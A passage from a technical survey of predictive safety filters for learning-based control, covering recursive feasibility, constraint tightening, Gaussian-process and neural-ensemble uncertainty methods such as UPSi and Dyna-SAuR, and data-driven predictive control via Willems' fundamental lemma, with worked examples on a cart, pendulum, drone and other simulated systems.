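- x₀ = the present state,
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) for each step of the plan,
- every xᵢ and uᵢ within its limits,
- x_N in a terminal set S.

As in MPC, the system carries out only the first input, u₀, before the optimiser plans again. If a safe plan can begin with the proposed action, the distance between that action and u₀ is zero, and the system carries out the action unchanged. The rest of the plan only has to show that the system can stay safe after u₀.

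*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) requires S to be an invariant set inside the limits, with a known controller κ that keeps the system in S using permitted actions.

### Why a safe plan never runs out

Recursive feasibility means that if a safe plan exists now, one will exist at the next step. The proof builds the next plan out of the old one:

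1. At step k the optimiser has found actions u₀ to u_N₋₁ and states x₀ to x_N, with x_N in S.
2. The system carries out u₀. If the model is exact, the new state is x₁, as predicted.
3. Drop u₀ from the old plan and add κ(x_N) at the end. This again gives N actions.
4. These actions lead through x₂ to x_N and then to one new state. The old plan kept x₁ to x_N₋₁ within the limits, x_N lies in S and therefore within the limits, and the new state lies in S because S is invariant.
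5. The new sequence therefore meets every constraint at step k + 1.

The agent's next proposal cannot affect this argument because it appears only in the objective. So if a feasible plan exists at the first step, one exists at every later step. An engineer can also keep the shifted plan as a backup in case the optimiser fails to return an answer in time.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's own version assumes less about S. The system may leave S after reaching it, as long as a known controller keeps it within the limits from the time it first arrives. Step 3 may then fail, because the added action need not lead back into S. Their algorithm therefore drops u₀ without adding an action and plans over N − 1 steps, then N − 2, until it finds a full-length plan again or reaches S.

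### The cart with a known model

Suppose the cart is 6 m from the wall and approaching it at 3 m/s. It can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s², and each action lasts one second. The motor can also push the cart backwards, so a full second of braking may stop the cart and then roll it away from the wall. The agent proposes zero acceleration. Let S be the set of states in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance, which is v²/2 if the cart is approaching the wall and 0 otherwise.

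After one second at acceleration u, the speed is 3 + u and the distance is 6 − 3 − u/2 = 3 − u/2. The cart can still stop in time if

3 − u/2 ≥ (3 + u)²/2, or equivalently u² + 7u + 3 ≤ 0.

Coasting fails the check because setting u = 0 gives 3 ≤ 0, which is false. The acceptable value closest to zero is the larger root of u² + 7u + 3 = 0, which is u = (−7 + √37)/2 ≈ −0.46. The filter therefore replaces coasting with braking at about 0.46 m/s².

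One second later the cart is 3.23 m from the wall and moving at 2.54 m/s, so it needs all of that distance to stop. The filter must now brake fully until the cart stops, whatever action the agent proposes. Changing each action as little as possible can therefore lead to a harsher correction later.

The length of the plan matters when S is small. Suppose S contains only carts that stand still or roll away. A cart moving at 3 m/s can stop within three one-second steps only by braking fully from the start, so a filter with N = 3 would require braking at 1 m/s² immediately. With N = 4, it would again require only 0.46 m/s². A longer plan can therefore make up for a small terminal set, but it takes more computation at every step. Model predictive shielding, a related method that Schoellig and colleagues describe, takes less computation by simulating one fixed backup manoeuvre instead of searching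 for a plan. If the simulation ends badly, it applies the backup, which for this cart means braking at the full 1 m/s².

Real systems only roughly meet the assumptions of the proof. Tearle and colleagues ran their filter on a 1:28-scale car on a track 0.8 m wide, planning 60 steps ahead at 80 steps per second with a physics-based model of the tyre forces. Their terminal set is invariant on bends of constant curvature, but the guarantee does not strictly cover transitions between bends. They also turned the track limits and the terminal condition into penalties so that the optimiser would always return a plan, though that plan could, in principle, leave the track. In the lap they report, a human driver deliberately missed corners and swerved at the wall, and the car stayed on the track throughout.

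### Leaving room for a wrong model

With a learned model, step 2 of the proof fails because the new state differs from the prediction. The usual fix is *constraint tightening*, which means planning with stricter limits, as robust MPC does.

Suppose the state x is a single number that must stay below 1, its dynamics are x⁺ = x + u, and each one-step prediction may be wrong by up to 0.1. The planner requires the predicted state i steps ahead to stay below 1 − 0.1i, so the old plan's prediction for four steps ahead was below 0.6. One step later, that state is three steps ahead, and the prediction error may have raised its predicted value by up to 0.1, which keeps it below the three-step limit of 0.7. The same holds for the other remaining steps, so the rest of the old plan is still acceptable.

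Margins that grow by 0.1 per step use up all the room between 0 and 1 in ten steps. They can grow more slowly if feedback corrects the errors along the way. Wabersich and Zeilinger assume that some controller could pull the system back towards its planned path, shrinking a measure of the deviation by a factor ρ < 1 at each step. They then tighten the limits i steps ahead by the fraction

εᵢ = ε (1 − √ρⁱ) / (1 − √ρ).

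The filter never runs this controller. The proof only requires that it exists, because replanning does the correcting.

One test of the filter used a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180° without passing 185°. With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the 185° limit tightened to about 181° one step ahead and 114° twenty steps ahead. The pendulum could still reach the top because each plan only had to bring it back down to a slow swing near the bottom. The model came from regression on the pendulum's own data and was updated after each episode. Plans could include only states and actions whose predicted standard deviations added up to at most 0.02, which kept the pendulum from going far into regions where the model's predictions were uncertain.

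After eight episodes, or 30 seconds of motion, the pendulum reached the top without a violation. The filter intervened less often as the model improved, and without it the same learning policy broke the limits. The theorem behind the method covers all future steps at a chosen probability, but it establishes only that a small enough model error is tolerable for every ε, without giving the size of that error. For the pendulum, Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the tightening by simulating many runs, so the safety of this example depends on how well those simulations represented the real errors.

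### Estimating a linear model while controlling

More explicit margins are available if the dynamics are linear, x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, with unknown matrices A and B and random noise w. Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, estimate Â and B̂ by least squares, choosing the matrices that best fit all transitions so far, with a small penalty on large entries. Their filter looks one step ahead. For limits written Hx ≤ h, it solves

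minimise the distance from u to u_prop
subject to H(Âx + B̂u) ≤ h − e.

If each row of H has length 1, every limit tightens by

e = d·n·β / √σ_min + √(2rn/δ).

The first part accounts for model error. In it, n is the number of state variables, d bounds the combined size of state and action, and σ_min measures how much information the data contain about the direction they cover worst. The factor β depends on the desired confidence and grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. The second part accounts for noise, where r bounds the noise variance and δ is the permitted probability of a violation at the next step.

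More data shrink the model-error term only if the data are varied enough. Suppose a scalar system x⁺ = ax + bu has always run under the rule u = −0.5x, and every record satisfies x⁺ = 0.5x. The models a = 1, b = 1 and a = 1.5, b = 2 both fit the records perfectly, but at x = 1 and u = 1 they predict next states of 2 and 3.5. More records under the same rule would not distinguish the two models, and σ_min would not grow. *Persistent excitation* rules this out by requiring the recorded inputs to vary enough to reveal the dynamics. Under this condition, σ_min grows in proportion to the number of records, so a hundred times as much data reduces the model-error term to roughly a tenth.

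The noise term stays the same however accurate the filter's estimates of A and B are. It is also larger than Gaussian noise requires. For one state variable and δ = 0.05, it equals 6.3 standard deviations of the noise if r is the true variance. The formula allots half of δ to noise, so 2.24 standard deviations would be enough if the noise were Gaussian. Farokhi and colleagues reduce this excess by estimating the noise covariance from part of the data, which leaves less data for estimating the model.

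The safety guarantee applies only when the optimisation has a solution. Suppose the state must stay between −1 and 1, and early in learning the margin for prediction error is 1.2. The predicted state would have to be both below −0.2 and above 0.2, so no action passes. The filter is therefore most likely to find no allowed action early in learning, when the agent has the least data.

Farokhi and colleagues also propose a version that plans several steps ahead, but leave open whether it is recursively feasible. The remaining actions in an old plan were safe under the old estimates, but new data can change the estimates so that those actions appear unsafe. To rule this out, they would need uncertainty sets that never grow in any direction as data arrive, a terminal set that is invariant for every remaining model, and a search over feedback rules instead of fixed actions. They warn that these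 requirements could make the method lose its computational simplicity.

### Gaussian processes

Many systems are too nonlinear for one pair of matrices to describe. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that learns a function from examples and gives a predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ for any new input. The designer supplies a *kernel* κ(z, z′), which sets how strongly the function's values at inputs z and z′ should resemble each other. In control, z combines state and action, and the learned function is often the error of a simpler physical model.

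With recorded inputs z₁ to z_M and measured values y, let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of recorded inputs, k the vector of kernel values between the records and the new input z, and s² the noise variance. Then

μ(z) = kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y,
σ²(z) = κ(z, z) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k.

Suppose the only record is y = 0.5 at input 0, the noise variance is 0.01 and the kernel is exp(−(z − z′)²/2). The predictions are:

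| New input | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Near recorded data points, the model's predictions follow the data. Farther away, they return to the prior mean of 0, and the uncertainty rises to its prior level. This uncertainty is epistemic, so it shrinks as data are added. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) treats the true function as lying within the band μ ± βσ with high probability, where μ is the predicted mean, σ is the standard deviation, and β sets the band's width. It enforces safety across the whole band.

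The band is reliable only if the kernel and its settings are well chosen. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this by learning a terrain profile from measurements with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process with well-tuned settings correctly became less certain across the gap, but with the wrong settings its predictions were biased and overconfident. A safety margin computed from that overconfident σ would be too small, and you couldn't detect the error from the formula alone.

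A controller turns the predicted standard deviation σ into a margin by multiplying it by a number that depends on the permitted risk. *Exploiting Differential Flatness for Efficient Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses a safety filter that tightens each limit on the next state by σ times a Gaussian quantile. For a 1% risk on a single limit, the quantile is 2.33. The combined risk of several limits is at most the sum of their individual risks, so with five limits at 1% each, the probability of meeting all five is at least 95%.

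Planning further ahead is harder because the model predicts one step at a time, and from the second step onwards its input is itself uncertain. A common approximation treats the dynamics as linear around the planned path. For a single state variable whose deviations grow by a factor a per step, the variance then follows

σᵢ₊₁² = a²σᵢ² + σ_GP²,

where σ_GP is the model's own uncertainty at each step. With a = 1 and σ_GP = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.2 after four steps and 0.5 after 25. If a feedback controller halves deviations at each step (a = 0.5), it never exceeds 0.12. The formula also assumes that the errors at successive steps are independent. A learned model that is wrong at one point is usually wrong in the same direction nearby, and four identical errors of 0.1 with a = 1 add up to 0.4 instead of 0.2. Schoellig and colleagues mention that some methods neglect these correlations.

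The margin also depends on the plan, because σ varies with the states and actions the plan visits, and the plan in turn depends on the margin. *Learning-Based Predictive Control Method for Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) handles this in a steering controller by repeatedly computing the margins from the previous solution and solving again. If the margins leave no solution, designers often replace the limits with penalties for exceeding them. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) does this for chemical batch processes and acknowledges that the controller then loses its guarantee of meeting the limits at the chosen confidence.

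Gaussian processes also scale poorly. Fitting one requires factorising the M × M matrix K + s²I, which takes work that grows with the cube of M. A robot that records 50 transitions per second collects 3,000 in a minute and 30,000 in ten minutes, and the larger set needs a thousand times as much arithmetic. Engineers therefore use a subset of the data or an approximation. Regression on a fixed list of functions scales linearly with the data, but the designer must choose the right functions. Ensembles of neural networks can handle large data sets but give less dependable uncertainty estimates.

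### What the margin costs on unknown terrain

Schoellig and colleagues put their terrain model to work in a second simulated example, in which a car has to reach a target without exceeding a speed of 0.6. The bumps are only 0.01 high but so closely spaced that the slope reaches 18%, so a controller that misjudges the terrain also misjudges how fast gravity will push the car. The learned model here sits inside a full predictive controller, which plans the whole drive itself, but the tightening works as it would in a filter:

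|v| + βσ ≤ 0.6.

With β = 2 and σ = 0.05, the planned speed can be at most 0.5. If more data reduce σ to 0.02, this limit rises to 0.56.

With β = 0, the controller used only the mean prediction, and the car exceeded the speed limit. Raising β to 2 eliminated the violations but increased the cost, which mainly penalises distance from the target. Schoellig and colleagues then added measurements from the part of the terrain that the original data had missed. With β still at 2, the cost fell and the car stayed within the limit. Part of the earlier increase in cost therefore came from the controller's caution where data were missing. The result comes from one small simulation with a well-chosen kernel, so it does not show that two standard deviations are enough elsewhere.

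### When the policy proposes several alternatives

The filters described so far stay close to a single proposed action. Some learned policies instead assign different probabilities to several manoeuvres, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. If the most likely manoeuvre is blocked, the nearest safe action may be to stop in front of the obstruction, even though another manoeuvre is open.

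Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, describe the proposals by a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted sum of bell curves over whole trajectories, with one curve for each manoeuvre. They replace the distance to one action with the KL divergence of the filter's output from this mixture. Since the filter returns a single trajectory, they model its output as a very narrow bell curve. As the width shrinks to zero, minimising the divergence becomes the same as choosing the safe trajectory x with the highest probability density P(x) under the mixture:

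minimise −log P(x) subject to the dynamics and the limits.

Suppose a policy assigns weight 0.7 to passing at position +1 and 0.3 to passing at −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. A wall blocks everything above 0.2. A filter that follows only the likelier manoeuvre moves to 0.2 and gets stuck beside the wall. A filter that uses the full mixture scores position 0.2 at about 0.02 and position −1 at 0.3, omitting a common factor, so it switches sides. If the wall blocked only positions above 0.9, position 0.9 would score 0.66 and the filter would stay on the right.

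A simulation tested this method on a car that could park in any of four places. In half of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the manoeuvres that the policy initially favoured. One filter used for comparison followed only the most likely manoeuvre. Another, the parallel filter, corrected all four separately and chose the one with the highest predicted reward. The table shows how many of 50 runs reached a parking place within 50 seconds.

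| Filter | Blocked, 1 s plan | Blocked, 2 s plan | Open, 1 s plan | Open, 2 s plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest manoeuvre only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Parallel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Mixture | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

No filter allowed a collision, so they differed only in performance. When the other filters failed, the car typically stopped safely and stayed stopped. With four manoeuvres and two-second plans, the mixture filter took about 80 milliseconds per step, compared with 237 to 351 for the parallel filter, so only the mixture filter would fit within the car's 100-millisecond time step.

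Jun and Joa also derive a bound on how much the filter can reduce reward. The bound grows with the square root of the largest divergence between the filtered and original policies, and it requires that divergence to be finite. However, the method uses the limiting case in which the filter returns exactly one trajectory. Such a filter has infinite divergence from any smooth distribution, so the bound does not cover it.

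The optimiser may also miss the better manoeuvre. In the example with the wall at 0.2, the score falls at first as the car moves left from the wall, so a solver that searches only nearby plans can remain stuck there. Jun and Joa acknowledge that their solver finds only local solutions. Their plans also have no terminal set, so the proof that reuses the old plan does not apply. They state that the filter does not guarantee recursive feasibility.

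## Can neural network models be trusted to predict danger?

Gaussian processes slow down as data accumulate, so much of model-based reinforcement learning uses neural networks instead. A network can learn from millions of transitions, but it returns a prediction for every input, however far from its training data. A safety filter therefore needs some way to tell which predictions the training data support.

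The usual tool is the *probabilistic ensemble*, a group of networks (often five or seven) that learn the same dynamics. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2026) explains that each network trains on a different random resample of the data and predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness in the system itself, which more data cannot remove. *Epistemic* uncertainty appears as disagreement between the networks' means. Their predictions nearly coincide near the training data, because all the networks have to fit much the same records, but can diverge far from it, where there are no records to fit.

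### How a planner exploits a wrong model

Suppose an engineer has recorded the cart's braking only with the pedal pressed halfway or less. Deceleration rises in proportion to pedal travel, reaching 1 m/s² at halfway. Beyond that point the wheels slip, and deceleration stays at 1 m/s². A network trained on these records might continue the straight line and predict 2 m/s² at full pedal.

The cart is again 5.5 m from the wall at 3 m/s, and the agent proposes to coast for half a second. That would leave 4 m, but the cart needs 4.5 m to stop. A plan that brakes at half pedal fails the filter's check, but one that brakes at full pedal passes because the model wrongly predicts a stop within 2.25 m. The filter therefore approves the coasting, and the cart hits the wall at 1 m/s.

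The optimiser chose the one pedal position where the model was wrong because it searches for any plan that meets the constraints, and so tends to find plans for which the model is too optimistic. This is called *model exploitation*. Suppose the optimiser considers 100 plans that would all end in a crash, and the model wrongly classifies each one as safe with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. The chance that it classifies at least one as safe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A model that classifies 98% of such plans correctly can therefore be a poor basis for a search.

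An agent that learns inside a model finds behaviour that earns more reward there than on the real system. *All Models are Wrong* gives a bound on this gap that grows with the length of the simulated run and with the model's worst error in the region where the agent uses it. Shorter runs reduce the gap, but they can end before a danger appears. The alternative is to use the model only where it is accurate.

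### Planning only where the networks agree

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, apply this idea to the predictive safety filter. Their version, UPSi, also requires every state the plan might reach to lie where the ensemble's predictions have low uncertainty.

UPSi first separates noise from model error. For a single state variable, let network e predict the mean μₑ and the variance σₑ². The combined noise variance σ̄², mean μ̄ and disagreement d² are

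1/σ̄² = average of 1/σₑ²,
μ̄ = σ̄² · average of μₑ/σₑ²,
d² = average of (μₑ − μ̄)².

The certainty measure is the share of the total variance that is due to noise:

G = σ̄² / (σ̄² + d²).

The agreement measure G is 1 when the networks agree perfectly and approaches 0 as they diverge. When there are several state variables, UPSi averages G over them. It treats a state and action as certain if this average is at least a threshold ξ, which was 0.9 in two of the experiments and 0.7 in the third.

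For example, let three networks predict the cart's distance from the wall, each with a noise variance of 0.01:

| Predicted distances (m) | Disagreement d² | Certainty G |
|---|---|---|
| 2.98, 3.00, 3.02 | 0.0003 | 0.97 |
| 2.90, 3.00, 3.10 | 0.0067 | 0.60 |
| 2.50, 3.00, 3.50 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The combined prediction is 3.00 m in every row, but only the first row passes a threshold of 0.9.

UPSi then computes where noise could take the system. Around each planned state z it places an ellipsoid, the set of states x with

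(x − z)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − z) ≤ 1,

where the matrix P sets the ellipsoid's size and shape. The present state is known, so the first ellipsoid is a single point. At each later step, UPSi passes the previous ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the dynamics, adds the new noise and adds a bound on the error of the linear approximation. The exact sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so UPSi replaces it with a slightly larger one. If A and B are the shape matrices of the two, the replacement has the shape matrix

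(1 + 1/β) A + (1 + β) B, with β = √(trace A / trace B).

For a single state variable, this simply adds the two radii. If the noise level is constant and the plan includes no feedback, the radius R then grows as

Rₙ₊₁ = |F| Rₙ + W + ½ ℓ Rₙ²,

where F is the slope of the dynamics, W is the radius of one step's noise and ℓ limits how quickly the slope can change. With F = 1, W = 0.1 and ℓ = 0.5, the radius is 0.1 after one step, 0.58 after five and 3.0 after ten. Without the last term it would be only 1.0 after ten steps. The growth feeds on itself because a larger set makes the linear approximation worse. Feedback can stop it. If a one-unit action moves the state by one unit and the plan corrects half of each deviation, the radius in this example stays below 0.31, even though UPSi then uses a larger error term.

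Every ellipsoid must lie within the state limits, and the last one must lie within the terminal set. The certainty constraint also covers the whole ellipsoid. If G can change by at most ℓ_G per unit of distance, the constraint holds if the centre scores at least ξ + ℓ_G R (again without feedback). With ξ = 0.9, ℓ_G = 0.5 and R = 0.1, this condition requires a score of 0.95. Once R exceeds 0.2, no score is high enough, so the certainty constraint also limits how far ahead UPSi can plan.

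In the pedal example, the networks might predict very different decelerations at full pedal. UPSi would then reject any plan that relies on full pedal, find no safe way to continue after coasting, and make the cart brake earlier.

### What the proof assumes

Frauenknecht, Kesper and their co-authors prove that the ellipsoids contain every state the real system could reach. The proof of this and of the filter's continuing safety rests on several assumptions:

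- Inside the certain region, the model's mean prediction equals the true mean, so its bias is negligible.
- The networks do not underestimate the noise there, and the noise is bounded.
- The engineer knows constants that limit how sharply the dynamics curve and how quickly the noise level and the certainty measure change.
- An initial controller keeps the system inside a safe terminal set, and data from this controller make the model certain there.
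- The certain region never shrinks as data accumulate.

Recursive feasibility also requires that the terminal controller keep the whole ellipsoid inside the terminal set without letting it grow past a fixed size, and that the ellipsoids in each new plan be no larger than the matching ones in the old plan.

The first assumption, that the networks are right where they agree, is the crucial one. The safety guarantee follows mathematically from this assumption, but the derivation gives no evidence that the assumption is true.

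Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the ellipsoids on a simulated cart-pole by running 100,000 trajectories from one starting state, and the ellipsoids contained them. They trained the ensemble on ample data and took the smoothness constants and the noise bound as known. The result supports the calculation under these favourable conditions, but nobody would have those constants for an unknown system.

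### What the tested filter left out

The researchers combined a simpler version of UPSi with a learning agent. This version ignored the error of the linear approximation, planned without feedback and required only the centre of each ellipsoid to be certain. It also added variances, as if the noise at each step were independent, whereas the full version adds worst cases. In the one-variable example, adding variances gives a radius of 0.32 after ten steps instead of 3.0.

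The sets were smaller still in some tasks because the researchers chose how much of the predicted distribution each ellipsoid should contain: 95% for the cart-pole, 70% for a pendulum and 40% for a drone. They also replaced the constraints with heavy penalties for violating them. If the solver still found no plan, the filter replayed the last valid one, and if that ran out, it applied the agent's action unfiltered. Frauenknecht and co-authors state that these simplifications break the formal guarantees.

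The researchers also changed how UPSi enlarges its terminal set as it learns. In theory, every state on a plan that safely reaches the old terminal set can join the new one. The researchers instead stored the starting points of successful plans, removed outliers and drew a convex shape around the rest. This shape can include states from which nobody has found a safe plan.

The simplified filter was tested in three simulated tasks. The pendulum had to swing up without entering a forbidden range of angles. The cart-pole had to move 1 m to the right while keeping its pole within 24° of vertical and its cart within 2.4 m of the centre. The drone had to climb from 0.5 m to 1 m without rolling or pitching more than 10°. The main comparison was with XMPSC, an earlier predictive filter that uses an ensemble but has no certainty constraint. Both filters were used with MBPO, a standard model-based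 learning algorithm. The other baselines were SAC, a standard model-free algorithm, and MBPO without a filter.

Over eight runs per method, UPSi had fewer failures during training than XMPSC, most clearly on the cart-pole and the drone, and its returns were on a par with those of all the baselines. The paper plots failures and returns as curves without stating totals. It does give figures for how the filters operated:

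| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps per run | 25,600 | 51,200 | 102,400 |
| Steps with no valid plan, UPSi | 11 (0.04%) | 382 (0.75%) | 430 (0.42%) |
| Steps with no valid plan, XMPSC | 142 (0.56%) | 3,660 (7.15%) | 664 (0.65%) |
| Actions changed after training, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed after training, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Solving time, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |
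| Solving time, XMPSC | 0.25–0.96 s | 0.41–9.1 s | 4.7–37 s |

If a filter finds no valid plan at a step, replaying an earlier plan may still keep the system safe. The system can also fail despite a valid plan, because the model may be wrong. UPSi intervened more often than XMPSC but still found a valid plan more often, which is consistent with its lower failure counts. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the certainty constraint, because the two filters also use different solvers and compute reachable sets differently.

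A simulator can pause for a ten-second filter calculation, but a real drone would fall long before it finished. Only the pendulum version came close to real-time speed, at up to 25 decisions per second.

### Learning the filter inside the model

Eisele and colleagues' algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, trains a second policy inside the ensemble model. This *filter policy* determines which actions the agent may take, so the algorithm doesn't have to search for a plan at every step.

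In each state, the filter policy allows a half-space of actions, which means all actions u on one side of a flat boundary:

wᵀu ≥ b.

If the agent's proposal lies on the wrong side, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed action. An earlier method, DH-RL, learned w and b directly. But doubling both numbers leaves the boundary where it was, and many choices put the boundary outside the range of possible actions altogether. Dyna-SAuR instead learns a vector v with a length between 0 and 1, and computes

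w = v/‖v‖, b = (2‖v‖ − 1) · (sum of the absolute entries of w).

The direction of v determines which actions the filter allows, and its length determines how many the filter forbids. For example, a cart's motor force might range from −1 to 1. If v = 0.75, then w = 1 and b = 0.5, so the filter raises a proposed force of 0.2 to 0.5. If v = 0.1, then b = −0.8, and the filter forbids only forces below −0.8.

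A half-space fits systems whose next state depends linearly on the action for a given current state. Other systems can need a different shape. For example, when a car can pass a post on either side, the safe steering angles form two separate ranges, and a half-space that excludes steering straight ahead can include only one of them.

The filter policy earns a reward of 1 for every simulated step on which the state is safe and the model is certain. If either condition fails, the run ends with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for the γ of 0.99 used here. A run that fails after T steps therefore has a total discounted reward of

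(1 − 2γᵀ) / (1 − γ).

This reward ranges from −100 for immediate failure to +100 for a run that never fails. The expected reward also gives a minimum for the expected time to failure. An expected reward of 0 implies at least 69 steps on average, and 90 implies at least 298.

A filter that forbade almost everything could also earn a high reward, so training penalizes the length of v. Half of the simulated runs test the filter against the current control policy with added noise, and the other half against pure noise. Many runs start either shortly before earlier failures, where the filter still needs to improve, or in states from successful runs, where too much caution would reduce the reward most.

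Once the filter stops improving, the control policy trains with the filter in place, partly in the model and partly through 40,000 steps on the real system (a simulator in the experiments). The ensemble then retrains on the enlarged data set, which expands its certain region and lets the next filter allow more actions. In the cart-pole task, the goal was 4.1 m from the centre and the track ended at 4.8 m. The initial data came from far from the goal, so the certain region had to expand a long way before the agent could reach the goal.

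### How large was the reduction in failures?

Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with a Lagrangian agent, DH-RL, and Infoprop-Dyna, a model-based method that has no safety mechanism. They ran each method ten times on the cart-pole and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six actions. Walker had to keep its height between 0.8 and 1.2 and its torso within 0.9 radians (about 52°) of upright.

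The Dyna-SAuR paper reports at least a hundredfold reduction in failures on both tasks. On the cart-pole, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten runs. The paper plots the baselines' failures and the Walker failures on a logarithmic scale without giving totals. One more or one fewer cart-pole failure would noticeably change the ratio, so the absolute count is more informative than the factor of a hundred.

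The count excludes the initial data, collected without safety constraints over 30,000 steps for the cart-pole and 4,000,000 for Walker. The Lagrangian agent and DH-RL had equally long, also uncounted warm-up periods, so the comparison is fair in this respect. But a real walking robot might fall many times during four million steps before the safe part of learning began.

Dyna-SAuR achieved the highest return of the safe methods on the cart-pole and roughly matched the Lagrangian agent on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna achieved a higher return on both tasks, so safety reduced performance. Dyna-SAuR's return on Walker was good early on but then stagnated. Eisele and colleagues suggest that the method does not efficiently expand the region where its model is certain when there are many state variables.

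Removing parts of the method showed which ones mattered. When the filter policy learned w and b directly, it never became reliable. Without the penalty on the length of v, the cart-pole filter still worked but reduced the agent's return. Without the special starting states, failures increased.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

*All Models are Wrong* treats disagreement between networks as a good indicator of model error if the networks have enough capacity to represent the dynamics. But even networks with enough capacity can make the same mistake when they have the same structure and nearly the same data. Suppose three networks in the pedal example all continue the straight line and predict decelerations of 1.98, 2.00 and 2.02 m/s² at full pedal, with a noise variance of 0.01. The certainty measure is then 0.97, although the true deceleration is 1 m/s². UPSi would treat full pedal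 as safe, and the cart would crash as before.

A variable missing from the state can have the same effect. If every record comes from a dry floor and the state does not include wetness, the networks will agree just as closely on a wet floor as on a dry one.

Both certainty measures also depend on the predicted noise, which the networks may estimate badly away from their data. UPSi measures disagreement relative to noise. A disagreement of d² = 0.01 gives G = 0.5 if the predicted noise variance is 0.01, but G = 0.91 if the networks overestimate the noise at 0.1. The larger noise also enlarges the ellipsoids, which offsets some of the danger. Dyna-SAuR's measure is the entropy of what remains uncertain about the real next state after the model has produced a sample. For one variable, the remaining variance is

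σ̄²d² / (σ̄² + d²),

which can never exceed σ̄². If the networks predict almost no noise, this variance is small however much they disagree.

Averaging over state variables is another weakness of UPSi. The drone has 12 of them, so with a threshold of 0.9, one could score 0 as long as the other eleven scored about 0.98. If that variable were the roll angle, the filter could approve a plan with almost no information about one of the two quantities it had to limit.

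The most direct evidence that ensemble disagreement works comes from Eisele and colleagues, who compared five successive cart-pole models with the true dynamics. They used two grids of 6,561 states each and tried 32 actions in every state. Wherever a model counted as certain, its one-step error was below 0.01. The accurate region was considerably larger than the certain one, so the measure erred on the side of caution. However, the check covered only single-step predictions from one training run, on a system with four state variables, two of which were zero on each grid. If the predicted pole angle drifted by 0.01 radians in the same direction at every step, the error would reach 0.42 radians, the whole permitted tilt, after 42 steps. Dyna-SAuR stops simulated runs when their accumulated uncertainty becomes too high, but it calculates that uncertainty from the same ensemble.

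Some evidence also comes from hardware. *All Models are Wrong* describes a small, unstable one-wheeled robot that learned to race with the help of an ensemble model. After 11 minutes of real driving, its policy substantially outperformed a nonlinear predictive controller. The model was accurate enough to improve performance, but the result does not show how often it would have failed to predict danger. The safety results for UPSi and Dyna-SAuR are all from simulation, and both methods come from the same institute at RWTH Aachen University. Frauenknecht and colleagues, who include developers of both methods, acknowledge that Dyna-SAuR gives no rigorous guarantees.

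New data can expose a mistake that all the models in an ensemble share. If the cart presses its pedal slightly past halfway while it still has plenty of room, the weak braking is recorded, and the next ensemble learns that braking stops following a straight line there. Dyna-SAuR's repeated retraining allows for this correction, but the weak braking has to occur far enough from the wall for the cart to avoid a crash.

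## How can recorded trajectories take the place of a model in predictive control?

Data-driven predictive control can keep recorded trajectories and combine them to make predictions. A neural network ensemble instead compresses recorded transitions into a model, and the controller then has to estimate where that model is accurate. If the system is linear and its sensors are noise-free, combining trajectories gives exact predictions. A 2005 theorem by Willems, Rapisarda, Markovsky and De Moor specifies how much data this requires.

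The theorem applies to *linear time-invariant* systems, which follow

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), y(t) = Cx(t) + Du(t)

with fixed matrices A, B, C and D. The *output* y is what the sensors measure, which may be less than the full state. The cart, for example, might measure its position but not its speed. Adding two trajectories of a linear system gives another possible trajectory, and so does multiplying one by a number. A controller can therefore build new trajectories out of old ones without knowing A, B, C or D.

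### Willems' fundamental lemma

The method builds predictions from short windows of the record. A record of T steps contains T − L + 1 windows of length L, each starting one step after the previous one. The *Hankel matrix* of depth L, H_L, has these windows as its columns.

A recorded input is *persistently exciting* of order L if the rows of its Hankel matrix of depth L are linearly independent. A constant input does not meet this condition for any L above 1 because all the rows are identical.

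*Willems' fundamental lemma* concerns a controllable system, which is one that suitable inputs can bring from any state to any other. Let the system have m inputs and n state variables, and let the recorded input uᵈ be persistently exciting of order L + n, with recorded output yᵈ. Then sequences u and y of length L form a possible trajectory of the system if and only if some list of weights g satisfies

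H_L(uᵈ) g = u and H_L(yᵈ) g = y.

Because the system is linear, every linear combination of recorded windows is a possible trajectory. The excitation condition ensures that every possible trajectory can be written as such a combination. The n numbers in the initial state and the mL numbers in the input sequence determine a trajectory of length L, so the record must contain mL + n linearly independent windows.

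Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Dimension Reduction for Efficient Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, obtain the minimum length of the record by counting. The excitation condition refers to a Hankel matrix of depth n + L, which has m(n + L) rows and T − (n + L) + 1 columns. Its rows can only be independent if there are at least as many columns as rows, so

T ≥ (m + 1)(n + L) − 1.

### A prediction from five recorded steps

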